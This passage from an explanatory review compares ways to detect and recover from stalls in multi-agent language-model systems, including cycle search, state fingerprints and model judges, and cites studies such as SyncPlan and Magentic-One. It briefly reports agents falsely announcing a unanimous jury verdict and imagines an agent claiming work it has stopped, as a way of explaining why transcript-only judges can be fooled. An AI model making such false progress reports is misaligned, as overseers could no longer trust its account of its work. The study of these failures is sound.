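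Yang and colleagues' Force Speak rule ends a silence but may not end the stall, because it requires only a statement, and in the hall that statement could be another polite question. The program would do better to offer the chosen agent a list of actions that excludes waiting and talking. UNU's web form lets designers specify which actions are available and under what conditions, so they could withdraw "wait" after a round in which nobody acted.

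Forced action is safest when a mistake is easy to reverse. If the baker unlocks the door too soon, someone can lock it again, but a team may be unable to change a dinner order after the restaurant receives it. For the dinner order, the program could stop accepting messages and edits three minutes before the deadline, then wake the agent that owns the cart to read what has arrived and place the order.

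## Detecting a stall and restarting progress

A scheduler can make an agent act at a fixed time, but this also interrupts groups that are working well. A stall detector lets the program intervene only when a group seems stuck, but it can miss stalls and raise false alarms about agents that are right to wait.

### Five detectors on one log

In this invented log, the agents at the town hall stall twice and then wait with good reason. The meeting can start once the door is open and the lamp inside works, and only the carpenter can repair the lamp.

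| Steps | What the agents do | Shared state afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | All three return "wait" and send no messages | Door locked, key on hook |
| 4–6 | Each politely invites another to open the door, in new words every time | Door locked, key on hook |
| 7 | The baker takes the key and unlocks the door | Door open, lamp broken |
| 8–10 | The carpenter works on the lamp and reports "Still mending the lamp" at each step, while the others wait for the carpenter | Door open, lamp broken |
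| 11 | The carpenter finishes | Door open, lamp working |

A *cycle search* looks for a closed ring in the wait-for graph, which records who is waiting for whom. If each agent waits for at most one other, the search takes little compute, because the program only has to follow the arrows from the newest wait and see whether they lead back. The search never raises an alarm on this log, which is correct for steps 8 to 10, when both arrows end at a busy carpenter. But it misses the deferral, because a bare "wait" doesn't specify whom the agent is waiting for, and the polite loop, because the agents are talking and have not declared any waits.

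A cycle search would also miss standoffs like those in DPBench, where Hasan and BusiReddyGari found agents waiting by default, because those waits are undeclared. A program can try to infer undeclared waits from behaviour. *STCLocker* (2025), a tool that tests driverless cars for deadlock, uses only the cars' movements. It predicts the intended path of a stopped car and the path of another car, then estimates whether the first is waiting for the second. Inferring waits from a chat is probably harder. A cycle search also cannot detect an agent whose model never returns a reply, because no cycle forms. *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (2026) describes a language for writing workflows that cannot deadlock, but leaves non-returning calls to future work.

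A *state fingerprint* is a short code, or hash, that the program computes from the shared state, so that identical states give identical codes. Fingerprints are good at catching livelocks, in which the state keeps returning to the same few values. Suppose the detector raises an alarm when the same code appears for the third time in six steps. It catches the deferral at step 3 and keeps flagging the polite loop, but it raises a false alarm at step 9, because nothing in the state changes while the carpenter works. Adding the remaining repair time to the state would prevent the false alarm, but adding the clock or the chat would disable the detector, because every code would be new.

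*Message similarity* compares each new message with recent ones. It needs a few comparisons per message, plus a call to a small model if the program compares meaning as well as wording. This detector misses the silent deferral. Comparing only wording also misses the polite loop, because the agents keep rephrasing their invitations, but comparing meaning would probably catch it. If three near-identical messages trigger an alarm, the carpenter's third progress report causes a false alarm at step 10.

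A *no-progress counter* goes up by one after each step that reaches no milestone and returns to zero when the group reaches one. Here the milestones are an open door and a working lamp. With a limit of three, the counter raises an alarm at step 3 and a false one at step 10. With a limit of four, it raises the first alarm at step 4 and no false alarm during the carpenter's repair, but a repair one step longer would trigger one. The counter can detect stalls that the fingerprint misses. If the agents kept rearranging the chairs, the state would keep changing, but the counter would still rise. The main drawback is that the designer has to define progress in advance.

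A *model judge* reads the transcript and assesses whether the group is making progress. It needs no list of milestones, and it would probably catch both stalls and accept the carpenter's explanation. It also uses the most compute of any detector here, especially if it rereads the whole transcript after every step.

A judge that sees only the transcript may also accept false reports. For example, the carpenter could write "Still mending the lamp" after stopping work. Ersoz (2026), in *12 Angry AI Agents*, simulated a jury and found that agents sometimes announced a unanimous verdict that the jury had not reached. The judge therefore needs to see the shared state as well. Its accuracy also needs checking. In *International Joint Testing Exercise*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had human annotators and two model judges assess the same records of agent behaviour, and calculated how often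 they disagreed. For a stall detector, it would be better to count missed stalls and false alarms separately.

| Detector | Deferral, steps 1–3 | Polite loop, steps 4–6 | Useful wait, steps 8–10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle search | Misses it | Misses it | Correctly silent |
| State fingerprint | Catches it | Catches it | False alarm |
| Message similarity | Misses it | Catches it if it compares meaning | False alarm |
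| No-progress counter, limit of three | Catches it | Catches it | False alarm |
| Model judge | Probably catches it | Probably catches it | Probably silent |

Two detectors that need little computation work better together than either does alone. The counter can raise an alarm, and the program can then check the wait-for graph before it acts. At step 10, the arrows in the graph lead to a carpenter who is working on what the others need, so the program dismisses the alarm. At step 3, there is no such agent, so the program acts on the alarm. This works only if agents declare their waits and the program can confirm that the carpenter is working.

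Widely used software relies on simpler rules. According to *The cognitive companion* (2026), the agent framework LangGraph stops a run after 25 steps by default, and AutoGen can stop a run after a set number of messages or tokens, or when a text pattern appears. OpenHands, a system for coding agents, checks for five fixed patterns that suggest an agent is stuck. A 25-step limit would not trigger on the town hall log, which ends at step 11.

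### Explicit waits in SyncPlan

*SyncPlan* (You, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) deals with undeclared waits by making them part of the plan. A single language model, the coordinator, writes a list of actions for each video game character, and ordinary software carries out the actions.

The lists can contain two kinds of wait step. One makes a character wait until another has started or finished a particular action, and the other makes it wait until an object meets a condition, such as a pot being full. A run proceeds as follows:

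1. The coordinator reads the state of the game and writes all the lists in one call.
2. At every frame, or tick of the game's clock, the program runs each character's current step. A character at a wait step does nothing until its condition holds, while the others carry on.
3. When one character begins to wait for another, the program checks whether the existing arrows already lead back from the second to the first. If they do, the new wait would complete a ring, and the program reports a deadlock.
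4. After a deadlock, the coordinator writes a new plan. It also does so when a separate detector finds that events have made the old plan invalid.

In one example from a cooking game, the first plan sends two characters through the same tile. If each ends up waiting for the other, the program detects this, and one of them goes first in the new plan.

The search covers only waits between characters. If a character waits for a full pot and nobody is filling it, there is no ring, so only the second detector or the time limit can end the wait. The search can also raise a false alarm when a plan lets a character wait for either of two others and only one of them is in the ring.

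The second detector is a small neural network that compares the rest of the plan with the current state of the game and with recent changes. In validation tests it caught 99% of the frames in which the plan had become invalid, but 27% of its alarms were false. A false alarm just triggers a new plan, so You and colleagues accepted more of them to miss fewer real problems.

They tested the system on Overcooked, a game in which two players make soup. In the disrupted versions, a character might drop an onion or suddenly appear at another counter. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed.

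| Version of the game | SyncPlan | Best other language-model system |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 96.1 | 91.3 |
| Disrupted, "Coordination" map | 93.0 | 71.5 |
| Disrupted, "Ring" map | 88.3 | 76.0 |
| Disrupted, "Symmetric" map | 100 | 96.3 |

These figures give an average lead of 10.6 percentage points, although the paper's introduction gives 12.2. SyncPlan was also faster, taking 4.9 seconds in the standard game, compared with 38 minutes for DPT-Agent, its most successful language-model rival there. On the "Ring" map, one of the conventional game-playing systems did better than SyncPlan, completing 96.2% of tasks without a language model.

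In Honor of Kings, a battle game for two teams of five, SyncPlan completed 86.3% of tasks with a coordinator trained on the game, while DPT-Agent completed 68.7% with an untrained model. Most of that gap disappeared when both systems used the same untrained model. SyncPlan led by 72.1% to 68.7% with Gemini 3.5 Flash and by 74.4% to 71.4% with DeepSeek-R1, but both leads were smaller than the margins of error.

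You et al. also tested the effect of replanning at different times. On the disrupted "Coordination" map, the full system completed 94.1% of tasks in this experiment, and a version without the second detector completed 82.3%, though the margins of error overlap. When the coordinator replanned at fixed intervals, only 23.5% of tasks were completed, which You et al. attribute to new plans interrupting half-finished ones. In the standard game, where nothing invalidated the first plan, removing the detector made no difference.

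No experiment tested the system without its wait steps or its cycle search, so the results don't show how many deadlocks the search found or how often a new plan resolved them. Deadlocks became less common as the coordinator trained, but the training penalised deadlock more heavily than any other failure, so the coordinator may simply have learned to write plans that avoid it.

*Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* describes a design that keeps agents from forming a ring in which each waits for the next. An agent that asks another a question sleeps until it gets a reply. The question wakes the recipient and cancels any wait the recipient was in. Each new wait is therefore on an agent that is waiting for nobody, so it cannot complete a ring. The group can still stall if the agent that is awake does nothing useful.

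### Magentic-One's stall counter and its successors

*Magentic-One* (2024) describes an influential early design that combines a model judge with a counter. A lead agent called the Orchestrator directs four specialists that browse the web, handle files, write code and run it. The Orchestrator records known facts, guesses and the overall plan in a task ledger. At each step, it also asks itself five questions, including whether the team is making progress and who should speak next, and records the answers in a progress ledger.

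If the Orchestrator judges that the team is looping or making no progress, a counter goes up by one. In the published experiments, the team carried on until the counter exceeded two, which gave it some chance to recover from small errors by itself. The Orchestrator then returned to the task ledger and, according to *Optimizing Sequential Multi-Step Tasks with Parallel LLM Agents* (2025), reflected on the failure and wrote a new plan.

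If a system limits stalls within each plan but not the number of plans, a team could write one failing plan after another. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) presents a tool that searches the code of agent systems for loops with no effective limit. The tool counts a cap on an inner loop as a limit on the outer loop only if the cap also controls the outer loop.

Later systems changed who makes these decisions. In *Magentic-UI* (2025), the Orchestrator still fills in a progress ledger, which now includes an explicit question about whether to replan. But a new plan needs the user's approval, so the user can reject a bad one, though the agents may have to wait for an answer.

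Osama, Ehab and AbuElkheir (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM Orchestration Under Horizontal Knowledge Partitioning*, used code to measure progress. Their coordinator, a language model, had to solve a logic puzzle about who lives in each of four houses, with what colour, pet and drink. Three agents had different clues, one about which facts go together, another about neighbours, and the third about what could be ruled out. The agents could not talk to one another. In each round, the coordinator chose an agent and a question, and the program used the answer to update a shared table of remaining possibilities.

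The program took a fingerprint of the table after each round and increased a counter if the table had not changed. When the counter reached a lower limit, the coordinator had to replan, and when it reached a higher one, the run ended as a stall. The researchers compared language-model agents with symbolic agents, which are conventional programs that draw only the conclusions their clues support.

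| Agents | Rounds | Rounds with progress | Checked answers that fit the agent's own clues (%) | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, clues in plain English | 48 | 13 | 89 | Yes |
| Language models, clues in logical notation | 40 | 14 | 81 | Yes |
| Symbolic agents | 31 | 5 | 100 | No |

The language-model agents ruled out 4 possibilities in one run and 12 in the other without support from their clues, so some of their progress may have come from lucky guesses. The symbolic agents never guessed, and they gave the same answer whenever the coordinator repeated a question and the table had not changed. The coordinator still kept asking similar questions, and replanning did not help.

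A much simpler coordinator could probably have solved this puzzle. The third agent knows that David does not live in the first house, which leaves only Alice. The first agent can then place the red house, because it knows Alice lives there. Asking each agent in turn about every open entry should complete the table in a few more steps like these, provided the program rules out a name or colour for the other houses once one house has it. Osama and colleagues tried a version that appears to include this rule, but the coordinator still stalled. They report that another version, with checks on the coordinator's plan, solved the puzzle, but they give no detailed results for it, and all of this evidence comes from one puzzle.

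### Recovery, from a reminder to a human decision

Once the program has confirmed a stall, it can try a mild remedy, check whether the group is making progress again, and try a stronger remedy if it isn't.

A *reminder* describes what has not changed and names an available action, for example "The door has been locked for three steps, and the key is on its hook." It suits deferral and discussion loops. The program should address it to one agent, because three identical agents that get the same reminder may all reach for the key. The evidence is mostly anecdotal. In AI Village, for example, an agent stopped posting that it was waiting when another agent asked what it could do instead. Ersoz tested an instruction to be open-minded from the start of the run. It raised the average number of changed votes from 2 to 6 per run for Llama 4 Scout but had no effect on GPT-4o, with three runs for each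 combination of model and prompt.

A *summary with fresh context* replaces the transcript with a short account of the goal, the current state and any decisions so far. It suits discussion loops because the agents no longer see a long run of polite messages and add another. It does not resolve a deadlock, since the agents still hold the same resources. The summary must also record what each agent has promised to do, or two agents may start the same job.

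*Constitutional Gating and Deterministic Recovery for Multi-Agent LLM Negotiation* (Nakatsu and Wang, 2026) seems at first to provide strong evidence for this remedy. Its sales agents tried to arrange a meeting with a simulated executive, who demanded that they follow a link to a confidentiality agreement. The agents had instructions not to follow it, and the conversation stalled. The program detected the stall in all 15 runs. In ten of them, it erased the agents' record of the conversation and sent a fixed message, and the executive agreed to a meeting every time. The other five runs, which had no recovery step, all failed.

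But the program ended those five runs as soon as it detected the deadlock, so the agents had no chance to recover on their own. The fresh context didn't contribute to the ten successes either, because the researchers had written the fixed message to satisfy the executive's known rules, and each run ended with the executive's reply to it. In five of the runs, a model first wrote its own message, but a check in the code rejected it each time. A model judge had approved four of these messages. The check was stricter than the executive's actual rules, so some of the rejected messages might have worked.

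A *new plan* suits deadlocks caused by a bad order of work, like the two characters heading for the same tile, but it may lead to another deadlock. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) describes how reversing one wait between robots can cause a second deadlock, and how resolving the second brings back the first. A coordinator should therefore see which plans have already failed. SyncPlan shows that replanning too often can be worse than not replanning at all.

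*Random delays* suit claim collisions and livelocks. Suppose the baker and the carpenter reach for the key at the same time and neither gets it. The program makes each of them wait a random delay of zero or one step before trying again. They clash again half the time. After a second clash, the program draws each delay from zero to three steps, and after a third, from zero to seven, which reduces the chance of another clash to 1/4 and then 1/8. All three retries fail once in 64 cases. Because the range grows after each clash, the method also adjusts to larger groups without anyone having to know their size. Delays do not help with deferral, because the agents are already waiting. In DPBench, a prompt that told agents to vary their timing ended the deadlocks, but the agents chose the delays themselves and were not told to lengthen them.

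An *arbiter* is a program or agent outside the dispute that decides who goes first or whose version stands. It suits livelocks in which agents keep undoing one another's work, and claim collisions that random delays have not resolved. A program is enough when any choice will do, but combining two conflicting edits may require a model. Cursor used a neutral merge agent for this but did not test its effect separately. Putting a model in charge can leave a group just as stuck, as happened with the coordinator in the house puzzle.

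The program can also let a *claim expire*, as with the leases on coding tasks. This is the most direct remedy for a deadlock over resources. In the deadlock over the key, the lantern and the ladder, the program can break the deadlock by taking back any one of them and giving it to the agent that needs it. The best choice is the item whose loss wastes the least work.

With a *forced choice*, the program picks the action itself. This suits cases where agents keep deferring after a reminder or a discussion has run too long. *WhatIf* (Li, Shirado and colleagues, 2026) used it in a simulation that helps emergency planners explore evacuations. The 12,278 agents represent people at a university graduation ceremony, many of them in families or other groups. A language model decides where each agent wants to go, and ordinary software moves it. Groups may discuss their destination for up to three rounds.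 The program then chooses one for them, based on their earlier votes or the nearest exit. This guarantees that each discussion ends, but Li and colleagues did not compare results with and without the rule.

A *request to a human* is the right remedy when no agent has the authority to end the stall. The agents connecting the Mars colony simulator needed permission to merge code, and the three agents rewriting a server in different languages had contradictory instructions. Both stalls needed a human decision, which random delays or a new plan cannot supply. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026), a guide to designing agent loops, also recommends human approval for anything irreversible. The request should state what is blocked, who can unblock it and what the program will do if nobody replies, so that the group does not just wait for the human.

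### When the stall is the finding

A researcher simulating social behaviour may want to study a stall, even though it would waste time and money in a working team. Ersoz's simulated jury is based on the film *12 Angry Men*, in which one juror gradually persuades the other eleven to acquit a young man of murder. Twelve agents with the personalities of the film's characters discuss the case, and the program holds a vote every twelve turns. It ends the run if they all agree, and records a hung jury if three votes in a row bring no change.

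The jurors failed to reach a verdict in 17 of 18 runs. The other run, with Llama 4 Scout, ended in an acquittal. Failing to agree is a legitimate outcome for a jury, though 17 such failures would be a serious fault if the agents were choosing a software supplier. A program that forced a verdict would have hidden the main result. In the three runs that used GPT-4o with the standard prompt, the jurors began with eleven votes for guilty and changed an average of one vote per run. A majority rule would have recorded all three as convictions.

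The stopping rule also affects the result. The jurors vote every twelve turns, so each speaks once between votes on average, and the shortest runs ended after each juror had spoken about three times. Ersoz argues that the rule identifies genuine impasses, since the runs could have continued for up to 150 turns. But because they were stopped early, we don't know whether a vote would have changed later. Letting some of the hung juries continue to the limit would have tested this. The model that chose the next speaker may also have influenced the deadlock, and Ersoz did not compare it with a fixed rotation.

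In WhatIf, a forced choice could affect who survives. When a gunman entered the simulated stadium, many agents gathered in orderly groups instead of scattering. An emergency planner found this unrealistic, interviewed some of the agents, and learned that they were trying to reach a consensus before moving. Raising the limit on discussion would keep such groups in danger longer, while lowering it would make them look more decisive than the model's own choices suggest. Li and colleagues set the limit partly to save computing time. A researcher using such a simulation to predict casualties would have to try several limits and report how much the results changed. Li and colleagues present their simulation as an aid to discussion, not a forecast.

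Forced moves can also affect later behavior. After the program makes the baker open the door, the next prompts describe the baker as someone who takes the initiative, and the other two may leave the next job to the baker as well. Groups are also harder to compare if some stall more often and so receive more interventions. A study of group size, for example, might partly measure the effect of the reminders that larger groups received.

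To let others separate the agents' behaviour from the program's, a researcher should log:

- the shared state after every step, each agent's action, and the information it had at the time
- failed replies and default actions, marked separately from decisions to wait
- the detector's rule and threshold, and every alarm, including those the program dismissed
- the time, recipient and exact content of every intervention
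- the reason the run ended

Published results should separate runs that finished unaided, runs that finished after an intervention, runs stopped because of a detected stall, and runs that timed out. Combining the first two groups would overstate how well the agents coordinate, and combining the last two would hide the detector's effect.

The best way to measure an intervention's effect is to compare it with doing nothing from the same starting point. WhatIf saves the full state after every round and can start a new branch from it. A researcher could run several copies from the state saved at each alarm, half with the intervention and half without. If eight of ten copies recover after a reminder and six of ten recover without one, the reminder accounts for about two of the eight recoveries.
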